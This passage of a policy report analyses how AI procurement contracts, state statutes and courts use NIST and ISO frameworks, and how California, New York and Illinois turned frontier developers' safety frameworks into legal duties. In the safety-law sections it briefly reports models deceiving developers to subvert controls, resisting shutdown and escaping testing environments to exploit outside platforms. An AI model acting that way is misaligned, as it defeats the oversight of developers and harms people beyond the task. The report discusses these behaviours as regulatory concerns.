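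Royall wrote in September 2025 that the coalition's procurement committee was drafting contract templates, collecting AI contracts from around the country and looking for products that members could buy together. Royall called these "modest yet essential first steps". Membership is a poor measure of the coalition's influence because an agency can join and download a form without ever putting its questions into a contract, and no count exists of signed contracts that use the coalition's wording. The templates would probably spread much further if a lead state put them into a NASPO master agreement, because other states would then receive them by default.

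### Where federal and state terms conflict

California and the federal government conflict most sharply over bias. California wants vendors to explain how they keep harmful bias and unlawful discrimination out of their systems. The federal government wants assurance that developers have not built ideology into their systems. GSA named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma in its March draft.

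Suppose a company sells the same chatbot to California and the federal government, finds that it describes nurses as women and engineers as men, and adjusts the model to stop this. In California the adjustment is evidence of good governance. A federal official might accept it as a gain in accuracy or see it as an ideological judgment, and the company can't be sure which. OMB also lets agencies ask whether a company has changed its model to satisfy another government's rules, which would include a state's. If a state rule prompted the adjustment, the company may have to tell its federal customer.

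The two sets of terms do not flatly contradict each other, because both governments mostly ask for documents and a company can answer both truthfully. It could also sell each government a differently configured version, at some cost. But an honest answer to one buyer can create a risk with the other, and a cautious company might respond by doing less about bias or writing less down.

GSA's final clause has narrowed this gap. It drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reported that Tillipman welcomed the change but said GSA could do only so much while the executive order stands. Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological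 content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still pressure vendors for political reasons, though less easily than under the drafts. OMB's memo binds the other agencies, so a vendor may find softer language in a GSA order and the original principles in a department's own contract.

The governments also disagree about which companies to trust. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from the law firm Burr & Forman, describes the March draft as following the federal government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". In the draft, GSA proposed a term that would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and bar the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The term would have overridden safety limits that developers had set for themselves, and GSA dropped it in June.

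Newsom's March order is an unusual attempt by a state to keep federal purchasing decisions from spreading to its own agencies. When the federal government newly designates a supplier as a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer must review the decision. If the officer finds it improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. Without such a review, a state purchasing office would have good reason to avoid any supplier under a federal warning, even an unjustified one.

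Federal clauses can also apply directly to state and local governments, because federal law lets them order information technology from GSA's schedule contracts. In its March draft, GSA defined "Government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA under that law. Under that definition, a California city that ordered a chatbot from a schedule contract would have received federal terms on ideology, while the state's governor was asking vendors to show that they guard against bias.

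## How do statutes and courts turn an optional standard into a legal benchmark?

A statute can reach every lender, employer and hospital in a state, whereas a contract term binds only the companies that sell to the government. Legislators who want these organisations to manage AI risk often name an existing standard, usually the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and attach a legal consequence to following it. That consequence varies widely by state.

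| Technique | Where | How the framework counts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to run a risk program | Colorado, 2024 | It helps to decide whether the program is reasonable | Colorado repealed the duty before it took effect |
| Affirmative defence | Texas, 2025 | It can protect a company that finds its own violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Duty to consider | Montana, 2025 | A company must consider it, but need not follow it | In force |
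| Presumption of conformity | Washington, 2026 | A company that follows it counts as meeting related requirements | The bill died |

California and New York only make developers of the most capable models disclose how they handle outside standards.

### Montana and Washington

Montana's duty is the least demanding of the four. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires a company that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the NIST framework, the ISO standard (misprinted as 4200) or another recognised one. The company can write the policy after switching the system on, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. A company that read the NIST framework and rejected most of it for good reasons would probably comply.

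Montana's original bill was stricter. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, it would have required companies to have a way to disable the AI's control and return control to humans within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement and kept the risk policy.

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2157* (2026) would have given frameworks much more weight. It would have required a risk management program from anyone using AI for high-stakes decisions, such as loans or parole. A program aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equally strict alternative would have counted as meeting the bill's related requirements. European product law has long used this technique, called a presumption of conformity. It appeals to companies because they can prepare for one known text instead of guessing what a court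 will think is adequate. An amendment in the state legislature would have added the EU's AI Act to the list, so a company could have used its compliance with that law as evidence in Washington.

The bill came from a recommendation by the state's AI task force, whose proposals included a governance mandate based on NIST and ISO, according to PIA Western Alliance, an association of insurance agents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, testified against the bill on January 14 and warned of vague definitions, legal uncertainty and higher costs (CCIA, 2026). A House committee approved the bill on January 27, but the full House never voted on it. LegiScan's *WA HB2157* records that it died after going into the Rules Committee's "X" file on February 19.

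All four states referred to the latest version of the NIST framework, so NIST can change a state's legal benchmark by revising its own guidance, as it could with defence contracts. Dhiman reports that NIST is already revising the framework.

### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 was a forerunner of these AI provisions. It gives a business an affirmative defence against claims that poor security led to a data breach, if the business can show that it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST Special Publication 800-171, which defence contractors must follow, but the act doesn't require any business to adopt one. The act's requirements for the program vary with the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data, and Colorado's legislators used similar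 factors six years later.

Ohio's defence works against tort suits, which are civil claims for compensation by people who say they were harmed, so it can protect a company against claims by its own customers. The AI defences in Colorado and Texas apply only when the state attorney general sues.

### One lender, two states

A hypothetical nonbank lender with 200 employees makes car loans in Colorado and Texas. The example uses a nonbank because both states treat banks as compliant if they satisfy certain banking rules. The lender uses a model to score each applicant and has written a 40-page risk policy that closely follows the NIST AI RMF. Six months later, an internal review finds that the model lowers the scores of people with no mobile phone contract in their own name, which leads it to reject many older applicants with good credit. The lender removes the variable.

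**Colorado.** Suppose the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had taken effect. The lender's policy would have mattered in three ways.

1. It would have been compulsory. The lender needed a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the lender's size and the sensitivity of its data. A lender without a program would have broken the law even if its model treated everyone fairly.
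2. It would have helped the lender earn a presumption of reasonable care. The lender also had to meet the act's other duties, such as assessing the system's impact every year and giving rejected applicants the main reasons. The attorney general would then have had to prove that it was careless.
3. It would have supported an affirmative defence, because the lender found the problem through an internal review and fixed it. But the lender also had to prove that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework *and* ISO/IEC 42001, or with another equivalent framework. In the duty the word between them is "or". A policy based on NIST alone could therefore have met the duty without being enough for the defence.

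A lender that followed both standards but never noticed the phone variable would have had no affirmative defence, since the defence covered only violations that a company found and cured.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" but does not require a risk policy. A difference in outcomes isn't enough to prove intent, so the lender that overlooked the phone variable has probably not broken this law and doesn't need its policy as a defence. Giovanni Capriglione, who sponsored the act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Colorado set out to regulate high-risk uses of AI while Texas responds to harms from misuse.

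If a manager added the variable deliberately to keep older borrowers out, the lender can avoid liability by discovering the violation through a complaint or other feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. The lender must substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework only if it relies on an internal review.

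This defence is narrower than the one Fryc describes, in which complying with the NIST AI RMF is itself a defence. The Generative AI Profile is also an odd fit for a lender. It is a 2024 companion to the AI RMF on risks unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and a credit-scoring model usually outputs only a number. The lender could probably rely on the AI RMF itself as "another" recognised framework.

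The defence has little practical effect because the Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. It matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

### How Colorado dropped the outside standards

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024 but told legislators he was worried about its effect on the technology industry and encouraged them to reexamine it before it took effect, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*. That December BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, marked up the act with its proposed changes. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses objected to the act's impact assessments and broad risk management duties. Those duties relied on NIST and ISO.

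Legislators first postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, then challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had no plans to enforce the act that summer anyway, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal government's attempt to override state AI laws among the pressures that led Colorado to set up a bipartisan committee, whose proposal became the new law.

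Polis signed the replacement on May 14, about six weeks before the old act was due to take effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the new bill had broad support from both parties. State Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement.

According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops the risk programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST, ISO or any other outside framework. It gives rights to people who are assessed using automated systems. The lender must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the system's role. The applicant can then ask it to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision, as far as that is commercially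 reasonable. Notices that federal credit law already requires can meet some of these obligations.

The law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce it in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would take 40% of one full-time employee's time.

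The lender's 40-page policy therefore has a different legal effect under each law:

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Texas | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lender have a risk policy? | Yes | No | No |
| When does following NIST help? | When a court judges the program, and as part of a defence | When an internal review finds a violation | The law gives it no role |
| Can a rejected applicant sue under the act? | No | No | No |

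Legislators removed the outside standards because they removed the duties those standards helped define, including the duty to run a risk program. The recorded complaints were about cost and breadth, so the repeal is weak evidence of what Coloradans thought of the NIST framework.

Fryc, writing before the repeal, saw the use of outside standards in state law gaining momentum. That fairly describes the bills, but the enacted laws show less progress. The Colorado and Washington provisions would have given the frameworks the most weight, but neither took effect. The Texas and Montana provisions survive, but they require very little of companies. The bills that would help companies most are probably those proposed in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, which would protect companies from product liability suits, much as Ohio does for data breaches. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system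 in line with industry best practice and file a data sheet with the attorney general, while a company that uses the system would need only a risk framework that draws on outside standards.

### What judges do with industry standards

A court can use a voluntary standard even if no statute mentions it. To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That term is vague, so lawyers on both sides bring evidence of what careful people in the same business do.

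Fryc cites two decisions on using voluntary guidelines as evidence. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child had fallen from playground equipment at a South Carolina school. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard about national safety guidelines, even though they did not bind the school district. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

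The "not conclusive" limit applies to both sides. A company that ignored a guideline can still argue that it was careful in another way, and a company that followed common practice can still lose, because a whole industry may be careless. The classic example is the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of their competitors hadn't made radios standard equipment either.

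Many product cases instead use strict liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Most states still let juries hear about industry standards, because a product that meets them is less likely to be defective. A minority keep this evidence out. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a worker fell through a scaffold, and a Pennsylvania court upheld the exclusion of evidence that the scaffold met industry standards. These courts reason that the case is about the product, and that a standard mostly shows what the manufacturer and its competitors thought was good enough.

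Standards also matter when a jury considers punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct rather than compensate the victim. Following a recognised standard is evidence of good faith, but it does not guarantee protection. Fryc lists three cases in which manufacturers had followed industry standards and the courts were unimpressed:

- In a 1994 case, General Motors had resisted safer designs for economic reasons.
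- In a 2008 case, DaimlerChrysler knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it.
- In a 1995 case, the tyre maker Uniroyal Goodrich had knowingly put people in danger.

In each case, what counted against the company was what it knew.

### Will courts treat AI frameworks the same way?

These rules on evidence are settled, with some variation between states, but it is still a prediction that courts will apply them to AI frameworks. Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care, but the cited decisions on industry standards all predate the AI RMF. The one AI case Fryc cites, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), instead shows that people harmed by chatbots are suing on the theory that a chatbot is a defective product. Fryc acknowledges that courts have not yet settled whether product liability covers AI.

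Still, the first half of the prediction is quite safe, because the bar for admitting this kind of evidence is low. A judge who would admit playground guidelines has little reason to refuse a federal framework on AI risk. How much the framework would help either side is much less certain.

The NIST framework's vagueness would make it hard to apply in court, as well as hard to enforce in contracts. An expert can check a playground with a tape measure, but each side in an AI case could hire an expert with a different opinion on whether the company had followed the framework. The injured person would also have to show that following the framework would have prevented the harm, which is easier for a missing guardrail than for a missing risk committee.

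Fryc's argument that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI seems too strong, because these standards mainly describe how an organisation should behave. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes rather than any specific system. A company could hold a valid certificate and still release a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself. The certificate would help the company show that it was careful, but strict liability does not depend on whether it was.

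Following a framework also creates evidence. A company that follows the NIST AI RMF records the risks it identifies and measures, and in a lawsuit the other side can usually demand those records. Suppose the lender's review had found the phone variable in March, and the lender kept it until September because removing it would have reduced profits. A rejected applicant could sue under federal credit discrimination law, which allows punitive damages. The review would be some of the best evidence against the lender, because it would prove that the lender knew about the variable. A company that never looked would have no such record, but it would find it harder to convince a jury that it had been careful.

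## How did AI companies' own safety frameworks become legal duties?

The Montana, Texas and Colorado laws refer to standards written by outside bodies. California, New York and Illinois have instead required large developers of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. AI companies had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023.

| Text | Who is covered | What they must write | What they must follow | Penalty |
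|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Public reports on their models | Their promises | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | A safety framework | Their own framework | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that sign | A framework and a report on each of their most capable models | The Code, or EU law by another route | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking EU law |
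| California's S.B. 53, 2025 | Large frontier developers | A public framework on ten topics | Their own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025, amended 2026 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's S.B. 315, 2026 | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, with a yearly audit | Close to the other two states |

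### Promises without penalties

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at a higher level needs stronger safeguards, and in the 2023 version Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

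Meanwhile, in July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments did not require companies to write a safety framework, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The only legal risk was indirect. US law bars companies from deceiving consumers, and a regulator might have used that law against a company that broke a public promise.

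The British and South Korean governments got more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would name thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

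The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could punish a company for publishing nothing. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, some of which had joined the commitments after Seoul. Several original signers had missed the deadline.

### How the EU Code affects companies that do not sign it

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for developers of the most capable ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (1 followed by 25 zeros), a tenth of California's threshold.

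Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter write a framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model it covers. The Code requires every signer to assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of the large American developers signed, though xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

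Meta still has to deal with the Code because the AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

1. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the act. The Commission then mostly checks whether the company follows the Code.
2. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code.
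3. The Commission knows less about companies that haven't signed, and its guidelines warn them to expect more requests for information.
4. When the Commission sets a fine, it takes into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

A company that refuses to sign may still have to go through the Code line by line. The extra work of justifying each departure makes the Code a de facto requirement for companies that, unlike Meta, can't afford a large legal department.

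The act's duties on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until a year later.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

Before S.B. 53 became law, California tried a stricter bill, S.B. 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It would have let the state sue developers over severe harms and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State bills then moved away from liability and towards published safety protocols, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote S.B. 1047, added transparency rules for frontier developers to S.B. 53, a narrower bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by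 the technology industry weakened S.B. 53 as well. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

In the findings of California's SB 53, legislators credit the major developers with having "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They say reporting had to become mandatory because some developers' reports were neither consistent nor sufficient. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

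The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. For example, a company that had $2 billion in revenue last year and is about to release such a model would be a large frontier developer.

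1. It must write and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks from using its own models internally.
2. It must "implement" and "comply with" the framework.
3. When it releases the model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
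4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
5. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
6. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

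The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The second step turned a voluntary document into a legal duty. Before 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised might have received some bad press. Now the state attorney general can sue, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

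For the company in this example, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be 3%, or $60 million. A company could commit several violations, but the California penalty is clearly small for the firms it is aimed at. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers.

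### What New York and Illinois copied and added

Newsom's signing statement presented S.B. 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and negotiated an amendment that she signed on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

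| | New York's bill, June 2025 | New York's law as amended | California's S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Money threshold for the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as New York's law |
| Release of dangerous models | Barred for certain risks | No ban | No ban |
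| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The penalty and revenue figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the figures for the original training threshold come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

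New York's definition of a critical safety incident matches California's word for word. Both include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls", except during a test designed to draw out that behaviour. The New York definition appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for the insurance industry.

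New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and its higher penalty for repeat violations. It also created an office, funded by fees on the developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services. GRIP, a compliance news service, reports that the office will enforce the act and publish a yearly report on AI safety. The office can also make rules to implement the act, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions of who is covered. This rulemaking power could become the most important difference between the two laws, because New York might be able to specify what a framework must contain without new legislation.

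The governor of Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the other two. Its main addition is an annual audit, in which an independent third party checks a large developer's compliance, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's S.B. 53 already requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to send monthly updates to those who use it, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists such a channel as a way the Illinois law goes beyond California's.

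Bailey compared the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He supports their shared design and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York and Illinois copied California's law when there was little evidence of whether it worked. S.B. 53 had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed the amendment, and California's first annual summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027. Shipan and Volden's idea of competition fits better, in the sense that a rule is more useful when everyone shares it. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews quotes Hochul praising the New York law for creating "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Andrews also reports that the changes to the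 law followed pressure from the technology industry, which saves money when one document satisfies several states.

OpenAI has endorsed the three-state model as a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

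The laws that passed required roughly what the largest companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It is therefore hard to tell how much the laws have added. They certainly bind companies that had published no safety framework, and they stop the others from quietly dropping theirs.

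Professional networks probably helped the model spread too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on how to implement these laws, notes that one of its writers has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. DiMaggio and Powell would expect people who make such moves to take the same idea of a good framework with them.

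### Does the law reward a thinner framework?

S.B. 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company that promises less is less likely to violate the law. Suppose two companies sell similar models in California. Company A promises in its framework that two outside teams will test every new model for six weeks before release. Company B promises to arrange outside testing "as appropriate". When a competitor launches a strong model, both companies hurry, and A releases its new model after four weeks of outside testing and B after one. A has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, while B has probably complied despite testing far less.

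No Child Left Behind gave states a similar incentive, and many lowered their school standards.

Illinois's audits could strengthen the incentive. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework is more likely to catch Company A but has nothing to report about Company B. The audits would help more if auditors could also criticise the framework itself.

Several parts of S.B. 53 discourage companies from weakening their frameworks. A company must cover all ten topics. If it cuts a promise it has already published, it must explain the cut publicly within 30 days, and its employees and critics will read the explanation. But a company writing its first framework can start with a thin one without having to justify it, because the law requires each company to describe its approach to a topic but sets no minimum for how good the approach must be. According to the Carnegie report,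 one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be.

A company with billions in revenue is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to avoid a $1 million fine. It may worry more about lawsuits, where a broken promise would be useful evidence that it had been careless.

The record of changes to company frameworks is short, and it fits competition between developers better than fear of the law.

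In April 2025, five months before S.B. 53 became law, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added two risks to its framework: harmful manipulation and the possibility that a model might resist attempts to shut it down. The EU Code had listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks two months earlier. The Code may have influenced the change, though Google DeepMind had also been doing its own research on manipulation. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, as OpenAI did, have to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it.

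In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It had made that promise in its first policy in 2023 and a similar one in Seoul. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests were less clear than it had hoped about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that a company acting alone could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-funded state hackers, and that governments had been slow to act.

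The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The new text is arguably weaker on the most important promise but stronger on reporting, and the state laws also favour reporting over such promises.

S.B. 53 may have given Anthropic little reason to delete its pledge to pause. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If the pledge was only in the voluntary document, breaking it would not have counted as breaking the compliance framework. The timing does fit a legal motive, since Anthropic deleted the pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect. None of its stated reasons was about legal risk, but a company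 would be unlikely to disclose that reason.

Having two documents creates a milder version of the incentive problem. A company can keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, which it can change at any time, and limit the text the state can enforce to what its lawyers are comfortable with. The ban on misleading statements limits this a little, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. It would apply to a company that never meant to keep a promise, but probably not to one that sincerely changed its mind.

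### Who should set the standard?

One way to stop companies from cutting back their frameworks is for someone else to set the minimum. Governments took three different positions on this in late 2026.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the non-binding Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call is weaker in one respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which had a deadline and made each company name its own thresholds.

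California moved in the opposite direction nine days later, when Governor Newsom's office announced recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The agency proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

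Newsom's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. These incidents weaken the case for letting each company decide what is safe enough. A minimum testing time would remove Company B's advantage, because both companies would have to meet it.

The best argument against a state baseline, and the one behind S.B. 53, is that companies have most of the expertise and officials who fix a rule too early may lock in a test that turns out to be useless. The Carnegie report describes S.B. 53 as a way to gather evidence for writing later rules. But the state could set a minimum for each of the ten topics and still let companies choose their methods, though it would have to keep revising that minimum and hire people able to do so.

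California has not enacted these recommendations. Newsom had already signed laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors, which mandatory testing would need.

Congress first considered the states' approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier provisions would essentially have made the three-state regime federal, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. In July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same project, as Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version.

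By December 4 there were three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them for the newsletter Transformer:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
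| Main control | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards that models must meet |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A company's own framework would matter most under the FRONTIER Act, because the government would set no binding standard. Under the SAFE AI Act, government standards would largely replace company frameworks, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

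The SAFE AI Act would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which wrote the voluntary AI RMF, to require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues write that the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. This comes close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but it could bind every developer at once, which addresses Anthropic's complaint about stopping alone.

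Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House is moving faster without a new statute. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

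## Can federal funding conditions stop state AI rules from spreading?

A funding condition can discourage a policy as well as spread it. Race to the Top rewarded states for adopting common standards, but a government can also withhold money from states that pass laws it dislikes. President Trump threatened to do this over state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. By September 2026 the administration had not published the rule that would decide which states lose money, but legislators in Virginia, Missouri and Louisiana had already held back AI bills because they feared losing funding.

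### What the order set in motion

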